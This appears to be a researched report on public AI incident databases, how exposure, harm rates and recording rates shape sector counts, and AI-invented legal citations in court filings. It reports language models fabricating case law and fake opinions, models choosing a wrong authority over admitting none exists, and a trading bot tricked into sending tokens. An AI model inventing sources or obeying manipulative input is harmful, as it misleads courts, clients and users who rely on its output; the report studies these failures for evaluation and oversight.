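# Why AI incidents cluster in some sectors and where to test AI before deployment

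## What an AI incident record counts

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system led to harm. For example, a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, or police arrest an innocent person because a face-recognition program matched the wrong photograph. An AI hazard is an event or condition in which an AI system could have led to harm but did not, or has not yet. Since 2018, several groups have built public collections of such events, mostly from press reports, so that engineers, regulators and researchers can learn from them.

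These collections, and the court and regulatory files alongside them, cover the economy very unevenly. Courts have issued thousands of decisions about legal citations that AI systems invented, while banks and factories appear far less often. AI may do more damage in law offices than in banks, but lawyers may also use it more, or their mistakes may be easier to find. A bare count of incidents can't separate these possibilities, because it also depends on what happens between a harm and its entry in a database.

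### The three main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteer submissions. Anyone can send in a source, usually a news article, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an old one or falls outside the database's scope. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, and found that most contributors simply send in articles they happen to read. The database's leaderboard credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, roughly six in ten of the total, and all anonymous contributors together with 156. One person's reading therefore probably influences which industries appear.

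*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to ask about each submission: whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether harm or a credible near harm followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. Editors judge causation with a but-for test, considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near harm counts when something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. The database's incidents therefore include some events that are, strictly speaking, hazards.

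The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), where language models do the sorting. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A news-monitoring platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
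2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the most common label among them wins.
4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and decides whether they belong together.

The OECD records around ten incidents or hazards a day, or around thirty; it gives both figures on the same page. It doesn't independently verify the stories. Its definition of an incident covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition doesn't list financial loss separately, whereas the AIID's editors do, and that could matter for banks and insurers.

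The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open public resource. Anyone can submit a case, and reviewers check it against the repository's criteria. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC expresses particular interest in demonstrable harm and in controversies where secrecy about the technology played a part. The repository's scope is wider than that of the other two because it includes algorithms and automation not considered AI. It is also narrower in one respect, because the wording of AIAAIC's definition of an incident excludes harms that stay secret. The definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*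 (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), begins "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public".

All three databases rely on press coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,705 entries from them and could represent each entry with a single media article. If all three show few incidents in a sector, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because they may all be missing the same incidents.

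Entries also differ in how many cases they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. Duplicates arise partly because AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same death can become a new entry. In the AIID, entries undercounted harms instead. Twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because a few described whole populations of users. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count a recurring failure, once or many times, as an open problem. The choice could dominate comparisons between sectors, because one company's faulty algorithm that wrongs ten thousand customers may produce a single entry,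 while ten thousand professionals who each make their own mistake with a chatbot could produce ten thousand entries.

### From harms to counts

Suppose someone has cleaned up the entries so that each stands for one harm. Three quantities then fix the count. Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, such as decisions made, documents drafted or hours run. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The recording rate is the share of harms that end up in a given public record. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts run these three together, and their warning amounts to an identity:

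**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording rate**

It holds by definition. Exposure times harm rate gives the number of harms, and the recording rate is the fraction of them that somebody wrote down where the public can see it. Dividing the identity for sector A by the identity for sector B gives the comparison that people usually want to make:

**count A ÷ count B = (exposure A ÷ exposure B) × (harm rate A ÷ harm rate B) × (recording rate A ÷ recording rate B)**

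Some invented numbers show how badly intuition can do with this.

| | Sector A | Sector B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses of AI) | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 5 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Harms | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Recording rate | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 2 | 25 |

Sector A has 50 recorded incidents and Sector B has 2, yet Sector A has half as many harms in total and a tenth as many harms per use of AI. The counts alone don't show this, because each depends on exposure, the harm rate and the recording rate, all of which are unknown. Working out the harm rate from a count requires data on exposure and the recording rate from other sources.

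An incident count gives a floor, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number of genuine, separate harms on record. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases this way. For most of their work they compare one kind of harm with itself across two periods, which is easier because the recording rate cancels out if it stays the same. There's no reason to expect a law firm and a car plant to have the same recording rate.

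Harm rates cannot be compared when they use different units, such as harms per document and harms per robot-hour. To separate exposure from harm rate across two sectors, an analyst needs a unit of exposure that makes sense in both, such as a year of one worker's AI use. Without one, the analyst can compare only the number of harms, which is exposure multiplied by harm rate.

### The six filters

The recording rate is itself a product. In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters, all of which a harm must pass before it appears in a public database:

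1. **Detection.** The harm is of a kind that somebody can notice.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody recognises it as an AI failure, and doesn't put it down to bad luck or a careless employee.
3. **Recording.** Somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure.** The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture.** The database picks up the report.
6. **Scope.** The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

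Their example of a harm that rarely passes all the filters is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English isn't the main language, that gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. People who can't get loans may never learn that a model was involved, so the case can fail at attribution. Those who do suspect it lack the money to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has named the pattern. By contrast, when an American chatbot says something shocking to a customer, the exchange goes viral and the company issues a statement. That case passes the first four filters within a day or so, and the last two easily.

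A database's scope rules can also exclude well-known harms and errors. Under the AIID's rules, an invented citation in a private draft is normally not an incident if someone catches it before use. An invented citation becomes one when a lawyer files it in court. A workplace that checks its drafts carefully will therefore generate fewer entries than a less careful one using the same software. That seems right if the aim is to count harm, but it means that entries reflect both the software and the checking.

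Mengesha and colleagues say that the biases "compound multiplicatively", but they put no numbers on the filters, and pass rates are mostly unknown. Invented values can still illustrate the arithmetic. If each pass rate is measured as a share of the harms that got through the previous filter, the recording rate is exactly the product of the six pass rates, whether or not the filters work independently.

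If 80% of harms pass each of the six stages, 26% are recorded (0.8 to the sixth power). If 50% pass each stage, 1.6% are recorded. Two sectors with these pass rates and 10,000 harms each would have about 2,620 and 156 recorded incidents. A difference in pass rates that is not extreme can therefore produce a seventeenfold difference in recorded incidents between sectors with the same number of harms.

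A single weak stage can produce the same gap. If five stages each pass 80% of incidents and one passes 5%, the recording rate is again 1.6%. So a sector could detect nearly every failure and keep excellent internal records, yet be almost absent from the databases because its firms have no reason to disclose.

### Lawsuits and enforcement actions as evidence

Court cases and regulators' actions sometimes cover harms that journalists miss, and they come with documents. But they differ greatly in what they can prove, and a tally of "legal actions over AI" doesn't show these differences.

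A complaint proves that a named party made an accusation on a certain date. Its factual claims are allegations, chosen and arranged by one side. A formal finding is much better evidence, because a court or regulator has weighed material from more than one party and reached a conclusion about a particular event. However, it settles only the legal question at issue. A judge who penalises a lawyer for filing invented citations has found that the cases don't exist and that the lawyer failed to check them, but hasn't ruled on how often the software invents citations.

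Settlements are the hardest to interpret. A company may pay because it did what the plaintiff alleges, or because paying costs less than continuing the case. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to keep describing the conduct as alleged when a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, and to state a violation as fact only when a court or regulator has formally found one. If a company admits the event but disputes the blame, editors may state the event as fact but should stay cautious about the rest. Dismissals need similar care, since a judge can dismiss a case on procedural grounds without deciding whether the harm occurred.

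Popchanovska and colleagues point out that a press report of a restriction, lawsuit or compensation payment doesn't establish that it happened as reported, or that it worked.

In litigation, a court can force a company to hand over internal records, which an incident database can't do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that incident databases are voluntary and rely largely on public information, so they usually lack the logs an investigator would need to establish why a system failed. Even an entry that is good evidence of an incident may therefore be poor evidence of its cause.

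Counts of legal actions are also incomplete, because someone has to know that an AI system was involved, have suffered enough to make a claim worth bringing, and find a lawyer or interest a regulator. Lawsuit counts therefore don't make up for the weaknesses of incident counts, although the two kinds of record miss somewhat different things. Analysts also can't simply add the two together. Under the AIID's rules, a later lawsuit, recall or fine over a known event goes into the existing entry, so a sum of incidents and legal actions would count many events twice.

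### Three explanations, and a use for the answer

Three explanations could account for the uneven record:

- **Adoption:** some sectors have more recorded incidents because a larger share of their firms or workers use AI, which means more exposure.
- **Task structure:** some sectors have more because of features of the task that decide how errors arise, spread and get noticed, such as whether anyone can check the output or undo the action.
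- **Oversight intensity:** some sectors have more because people outside the team that runs the AI do more checking, inspection and compulsory reporting.

Not every explanation matches a single term of the identity. Adoption roughly corresponds to exposure. Task structure affects both the harm rate and the recording rate, since an error that is easy to check is easier to stop and easier to expose. Oversight could both raise the count by exposing more harms and lower it by deterring firms from causing them.

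The answer affects where to do pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing an AI system, alone or with its users, before anyone puts it to real use. Sidhu and colleagues observe that such tests cover the failures testers anticipate, under controlled conditions. Past incidents are an obvious source of failures to anticipate, but they are a much less reliable guide to which sector to test first. An evaluator with a limited budget cares about how many harms occur and how severe they are. A ranking by recorded incidents instead reflects the number of harms multiplied by the recording rate. In the invented example above, it would put sector A first even though sector B had twice as many harms, because almost nobody recorded the harms in sector B.

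## How recorded incidents are spread across sectors

The number of AI incidents on public record grew by more than half in 2024 and again in 2025. The Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). TechRound reported that Cybernews, a security news site, counted 346 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Late additions could explain the difference, because the AIID keeps adding incidents long after the year in which they happened. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026, and about 40 of them concern events from 2025.

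The AIID's roundups count entries by the date they were added, which gives a different series. Atherton (2025) logged 101 entries for August to October 2025, and the AI Incident Database added 108 over the next three months. Atherton (2026) counted 109 for February to April 2026. The count rose to 148 in the following quarter, partly because Atherton, the editor, had worked backwards through Kosovo's local press and caught up on older robotaxi reports. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harms occurred.

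The OECD's monitor grew even faster over an earlier period. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) analysed 3,494 of its records from January 2014 to October 2024. The monthly average rose from 12.0 records before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 95.9 afterwards. The paper reports this as a 4.6-fold increase, but 95.9 is about eight times 12.0.

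The rise in recorded incidents doesn't by itself support the inference in *The Watchtower Imperative* that deployment is outrunning safety work, because exposure to AI was rising too. Business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), while the AI Index's incident count grew by 55%. Recorded incidents per dollar therefore fell, but this isn't good evidence that safety improved, since many of the incidents are deepfake scams and business spending is a poor measure of how many scammers are at work.

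### Counts by sector

The AIID's sector counts come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Two CSET annotators independently classify each incident and record the sector where the AI was used. They also mark which incidents meet CSET's definition of harm, which requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and harm to an identifiable entity.

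This coding is partial and evidently old. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* are undated, and their sector labels total 268, while the database had reached incident 1618 by July 2026. CSET has therefore coded at most about one incident in six. Information and communication has the most labels (82), followed by arts and entertainment (35) and transport (28). The categories that include legal services, healthcare, insurance, finance and manufacturing have 33 combined.

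The right-hand columns of the table give a more recent count, sorting the 148 titles in the May–July 2026 roundup by the kind of work in which someone was using the AI. Titles are limited evidence, and another reader might classify one or two differently.

| Sector | CSET, all incidents (of 268 labels) | CSET, harm definition met (of 174 labels) | AIID additions, May–July 2026 (of 148) | Of those additions, deliberate misuse |
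|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | 8 (all professional, scientific and technical work) | 4 (same category) | 12 | 1 |
| Healthcare | 15 (includes social work) | 7 (same category) | 2 | 0 |
| Insurance | 7 (shared with finance) | 4 (shared with finance) | 0 | 0 |
| Finance | 7 (shared with insurance) | 4 (shared with insurance) | 1 | 1 |
| Manufacturing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leading sector differs between the two counts. Healthcare has almost twice as many CSET labels as the whole category that contains legal work, but in the 2026 additions legal work leads healthcare by twelve to two. Under CSET's harm definition, professional services and finance-with-insurance tie at four incidents each, so reclassifying one would break the tie. Only manufacturing holds a similar place in both counts, at or near the bottom.

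Legal work leads the newer count, but we can infer little from that about the summer of 2026. Eleven of the twelve legal entries are errors in legal documents or decisions, made by law firms, prosecutors, a tribunal and a person representing themselves. Only two of the eleven happened in 2026. The rest date from 2024 and 2025, and an editor added them later. Courts have issued thousands of decisions about invented citations, so the AIID's editors could add legal entries at almost any rate they chose.

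Adding up the incidents in several databases wouldn't settle how the sectors rank. Popchanovska and colleagues traced a New York case and a California case of invented citations and found each in both the AIID and the OECD's monitor, so a combined total would count them twice. The OECD's records include a field for the area of application, but *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* grouped them by theme. The six themes that were consistent across methods were autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, deepfakes, generative AI, social media platforms and algorithmic bias. None of these themes matches any of the five sectors.

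The low count for finance is particularly suspect. When Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who might use incident data, those in financial services were the most aware of gaps in monitoring. Some compliance teams relied on news links that coworkers shared informally. In the accompanying survey, finance respondents reported more difficulty with current monitoring than those in any other sector.

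### The sector that used the AI, or the sector where the harm landed

CSET's sector field records where an AI system was in use. Many readers of a sector count probably want to know who was harmed, and the place of use can be a poor guide to that. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most of the incidents it analysed harmed people who hadn't interacted with the system.

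In the February–April 2026 roundup, healthcare has two incidents if they are sorted by who used the AI, but twelve if they are sorted by where the harm occurred. Atherton describes two incidents in clinical settings. A sepsis alert nearly led staff to give a dialysis patient unsuitable fluids (strictly a hazard, because a clinician intervened), and a navigation system allegedly misdirected a sinus operation. The other ten were scams in which fabricated or manipulated videos, often of real doctors, promoted products such as weight-loss patches and joint-pain remedies. Sorting by user excludes these from healthcare because the scammers weren't healthcare providers.

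The count for finance changes even more. At least nine of the scams in the May–July roundup pitched an investment, a loan or a cryptocurrency. Counting them as financial harm raises finance from one entry to ten, just below legal work.

Classifying incidents by sector of use is better for pre-deployment evaluation. A bank testing its credit model will learn nothing from a fake video of a celebrity selling cryptocurrency, because the bank neither built nor ran the system that made the video. Classifying by sector of harm is more useful for deciding whom to warn or compensate.

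### With and without deliberate misuse

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs an AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify every AIID entry by intent, type of risk and severity, but not by industry. MIT finds that about half of all reported incidents were intentional, and that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The largest category of risk is malicious actors, followed by system failures and limitations. MIT also finds that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. Similarly, deepfakes made up 179 of the 346 cases in Cybernews's figures for 2025.

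Over the same years, the share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of such incidents could still have risen, because the total was growing quickly.

The May–July 2026 roundup sorts its 148 entries into ten groups, so readers can recompute a ranking without misuse. Four groups consist mostly of deliberate misuse: scams (27 entries), influence operations (25), synthetic sexual abuse (12) and other misuse of people's identities or likenesses (12). Together they contain 76 entries (51%), and removing them leaves 72.

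| Group | Entries | Share of all 148 | Share of the remaining 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in legal, policy, press and other formal records | 19 | 13% | 26% |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% | 25% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | 7% | 15% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% | 15% |
| Public-sector power and automated institutional decisions | 8 | 5% | 11% |
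| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% | 7% |

Formal-record errors, which include the invented citations, move from third place to first. The cut is rough, because the agents and cybersecurity group still contains ransomware and phishing, and the discarded influence group contains a few plain errors, such as chatbots misidentifying authentic war images.

For the five sectors, the effect of removing misuse depends on how incidents are assigned to them. If incidents are assigned to the sector that used the AI, legal work drops from twelve to eleven and finance from one to zero. The one finance incident involved a trading bot that someone tricked into sending $200,000 in tokens. If incidents are assigned to the sector where the harm occurred, finance drops from ten to zero, because all ten were deliberate.

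MIT's severity ratings are too unreliable to use for ranking sectors by serious harm. They have five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched or beat that figure, but it is low. The models did worst at assigning the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on MIT's finding that 26% of incidents are high-risk under the Act and 5% involve prohibited uses. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* also leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job displacement.

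### One entry or thousands

Each incident gets one entry in Atherton's list, regardless of how many people it affected. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images, which the list records as Incident 1585. A lawsuit alleging that a landlord used an algorithm to set tenants' rents in San Diego is also one entry. The same batch has eleven separate entries for legal errors, though Discord's mistake probably affected hundreds of times as many people as those errors combined.

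Counting each entry once pushes legal work up the ranking, and insurance and finance down it. If 5,000 policyholders joined a single lawsuit over one algorithm, the lawsuit would count as one entry, the same as one careless legal brief. Counting by claimant would turn it into 5,000 entries, three times as many as the entire AIID held as of July 2026.

Counting claimants is also unreliable, because the number often starts as the plaintiffs' estimate and a court may never decide how many claimants the AI harmed. A database that recorded events and people affected in separate fields would at least let readers choose which to count.

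### The 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, told insurance brokers in October 2026 that their deployer clients "barely register in the data yet". Deployers are organisations that use an AI system, while providers build or supply it. The data come from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and cover 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson published them on 16 September 2026 in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*.

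*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 599 of the 713 incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of the 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else. RAND's misinformation category covers false as well as deceptive content, so the 599 may include some ordinary professional errors.

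RAND counted only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Credit-scoring models, algorithms that review insurance claims and factory robots are mostly not generative, so most would be missing from this sample even if they did a great deal of damage. The finding is therefore much weaker evidence about lenders, insurers and manufacturers than about companies that use chatbots and writing tools.

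Counts of lawsuits also differ. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 American suits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times RAND's figure, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Gallagher Re concluded that deployers bear most of the risk. This conclusion is compatible with RAND's figures, which describe what past incidents and lawsuits were about, because Gallagher Re was considering who would be left with losses that insurance doesn't cover.

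Court records and incident records differ for other kinds of AI too. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared AIID entries with US federal court opinions. System failures and limitations made up 26% of incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15% of incidents, while opinions on similar topics made up 5% of all opinions.

Much of the harm deployers cause probably goes unrecorded, though they could also be scarce in these records because they cause little harm. Companies rarely disclose such harm voluntarily. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) searched 9,821 company annual reports from 2020 to 2026 and found only four that described an incident caused by AI. TIME observed that incident reports tend to name the large AI companies, so a deployer's mistake may be recorded under its provider's name.

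Deployers' losses are also hard to identify in insurance claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz attributes the gap largely to insurers filing many AI losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in a claim. Employees may also use AI tools without approval, which makes the cause of a loss harder to trace. Allianz has a commercial interest in businesses worrying about uninsured risks, but its account of the filing problem is specific and plausible.

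## Invented citations in court filings

AI errors in court filings are much easier to trace than AI losses in insurance claims, because the opposing side has a reason to look for them and judges often describe them in public decisions. The best-known error is the invented citation. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a language model asked for such decisions sometimes produces the name, date and reference of a case that never existed. Researchers call this a hallucination.

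### From prompt to penalty

Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, made the problem famous. The claimant's lawyers needed precedents to oppose a motion to dismiss and had only a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. It produced at least six decisions that didn't exist, with quotations, and the lawyers filed them. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of such decisions, the judge penalised them for defending the fakes as well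 as for the original mistake.

An incident gets onto the public record this way only if a model invents an authority, the filer doesn't look it up, the opponent or the judge does, and the judge then writes about it. This still happened in autumn 2026, and people no longer need to open a chatbot to come across an invented case. A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, as quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

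The opposing side often checks the citations, which costs money. In another recent case, a New York federal judge ended the litigation as a penalty for false AI citations. The judge then ordered the attorney responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found them, as Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

### What the database counts

Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. He includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Each entry is a decision, not a filing or a citation. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which one side's papers contained 23 fake citations, some added after the opponent had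 pointed out the first six. A decision in that appeal would count as one entry. The database omits fake citations that nobody notices and those that a judge notices but doesn't mention.

The database held 116 decisions from 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025). By late December it held 712, about 90% of them written that year, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's page listed 1,455 in May 2026. Robert (2026) gave the latest total, 2,334, in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* on 23 November.

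The number of decisions may now have stopped growing. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools.

Late additions could account for much of this apparent fall. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. The database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so about 230 older decisions were added later, an increase of a third. In May 2026 Charlotin told Scientific American, in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, that the flow had reached a plateau of around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but the first quarter's count has since reached 462. If the third quarter's count also grows by a third, it will reach about 500, and there will have been no fall up to that point. The fourth quarter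 looks more like a real drop, since 117 decisions in eight weeks is a pace of about 200 a quarter, although it has also had the least time for late additions.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and found that 1,492 of its 2,184 decisions (68%) came from the United States and the rest from dozens of other countries. Charlotin told Robert that the database covers the United States particularly well because court information is more accessible there. The US share is therefore partly due to a higher recording rate.

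### Who gets caught

People who represent themselves account for most of the American decisions. Vaquill counted 885 decisions involving them and 587 involving lawyers. The share of American cases involving self-represented people has been steady, at 59% in 2025 and 61% in the first seven months of 2026, based on figures in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026).

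The lawyers mostly work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases from the database that involved lawyers, covering June 2023 to early October 2025, and the 129 firms and public offices behind them. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than a thousand. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts caught in four cases within 30 days.

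Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so these figures don't show that small firms are more careless. Small firms plausibly still have a higher rate of errors reaching court, because a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a draft and may lack a good research subscription.

We know even less about which software was used. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, but six involved AI tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from Lexis, the two big commercial legal research services. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 lawyer cases. About 57 of those 117 mentioned ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers.

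British cases look similar. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of 100 entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the other 18% mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24% of entries and the High Court for 17%. Lee, a barrister, cautions that the collection includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI, and that entries aren't necessarily separate judgments. Lee also says the percentages don't establish which group makes more errors. Employment tribunals could lead the list simply because many people appear there without a lawyer.

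A narrower search found far fewer cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed published judgments and identified at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Some don't involve citations. In one, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement, with instructions to make it as tear-jerking as possible.

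### How often the tools are wrong

The standard error rate for legal research software, 17% to 33%, comes from a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues. They tested commercial tools that retrieve real legal documents before composing an answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, notes that vendors had marketed some of these tools as hallucination-free. Charlotin later reviewed such marketing and found that most of the main vendors had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

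Newer tests measure different things. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared AI products with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had ChatGPT models draft legal documents and then looked up the citations. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) checked each claim in answers about European data protection law and a national civil code. Demir removed the right answer from a multiple-choice test to see whether models would pick a wrong one.

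| Test | Systems | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Commercial research tools | A query that produces a hallucination | 17–33% |
| Vals AI | Three legal products and ChatGPT | An answer that isn't fully accurate | 19–21% (lawyers: 29%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight free ChatGPT models, 2023–2025 | A citation that matches no real case | 1.23% to about 25% |
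| Das and colleagues | Eight retrieval systems built for research | An answer with at least one unsupported claim | 8–48% |
| Demir | Ten mostly low-cost models | A wrong authority chosen when the right one is missing | 30–86% |

Only the Vals figures, which Xira reprinted, include a human comparison, and the lawyers did worse than the software. A 20% error rate in a research tool therefore doesn't by itself mean that the tool makes legal work less accurate. But the test doesn't update the 2025 figures for Westlaw and Lexis, because, as *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out, the market leaders didn't take part.

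Liu and colleagues have the most direct evidence on invented citations. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive versions of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in the oldest models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1 in late 2025, so newer models were not always safer. The test ended before the 2026 models came out, so it doesn't refute Charlotin's explanation for that year's falling numbers.

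The results from Das and colleagues need more caution. Their best system, which used GPT-5, made an unsupported claim in 8% of answers about the civil code and 20% of answers about data protection. They also report a stricter measure that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. This rate should never exceed the rate for unsupported claims, because every contradicted claim is also unsupported. But it is 17% for the best system's civil code answers, and four other results have the same problem. The true lower end of the range may well be above 8%.

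Demir's test helps explain why models invent authorities. Each question quotes a passage from a court opinion and offers several possible holdings (what the cited case decided). In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none". Most models still chose a holding in a large share of these questions. One explanation is that training and testing usually reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. A filer who asks a model to support an argument that has no precedent gives it much the same task as these altered questions. The models were mostly small and ran at low reasoning settings, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

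### How many fakes go unrecorded

Nobody knows how many filings contain invented citations, because nobody counts the filings that people write with AI. The nearest available denominator is the caseload of the federal courts. In a shorter account of their study, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues cite official statistics showing 633,000 federal civil cases pending in 2025. Langham took 524 American decisions for that year from Charlotin's database. That is about one decision for every 1,200 pending cases, or 0.08%.

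This is not a rate of false filings, for several reasons:

- The 524 include state court decisions, while the 633,000 are all federal. State courts hear far more cases than federal ones, so a matching denominator would make the fraction much smaller.
- A single lawsuit can produce dozens of filings in a year. Counting filings instead of cases would shrink the fraction again.
- Many filings cite no cases, and many people don't use AI to write them. Counting only AI-assisted filings that cite cases would make the fraction larger, by an unknown amount.

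The division does support the conclusion that judges write about invented citations in a tiny share of all litigation. Charlotin seems to agree, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But the division doesn't measure how often an AI-assisted filing is wrong.

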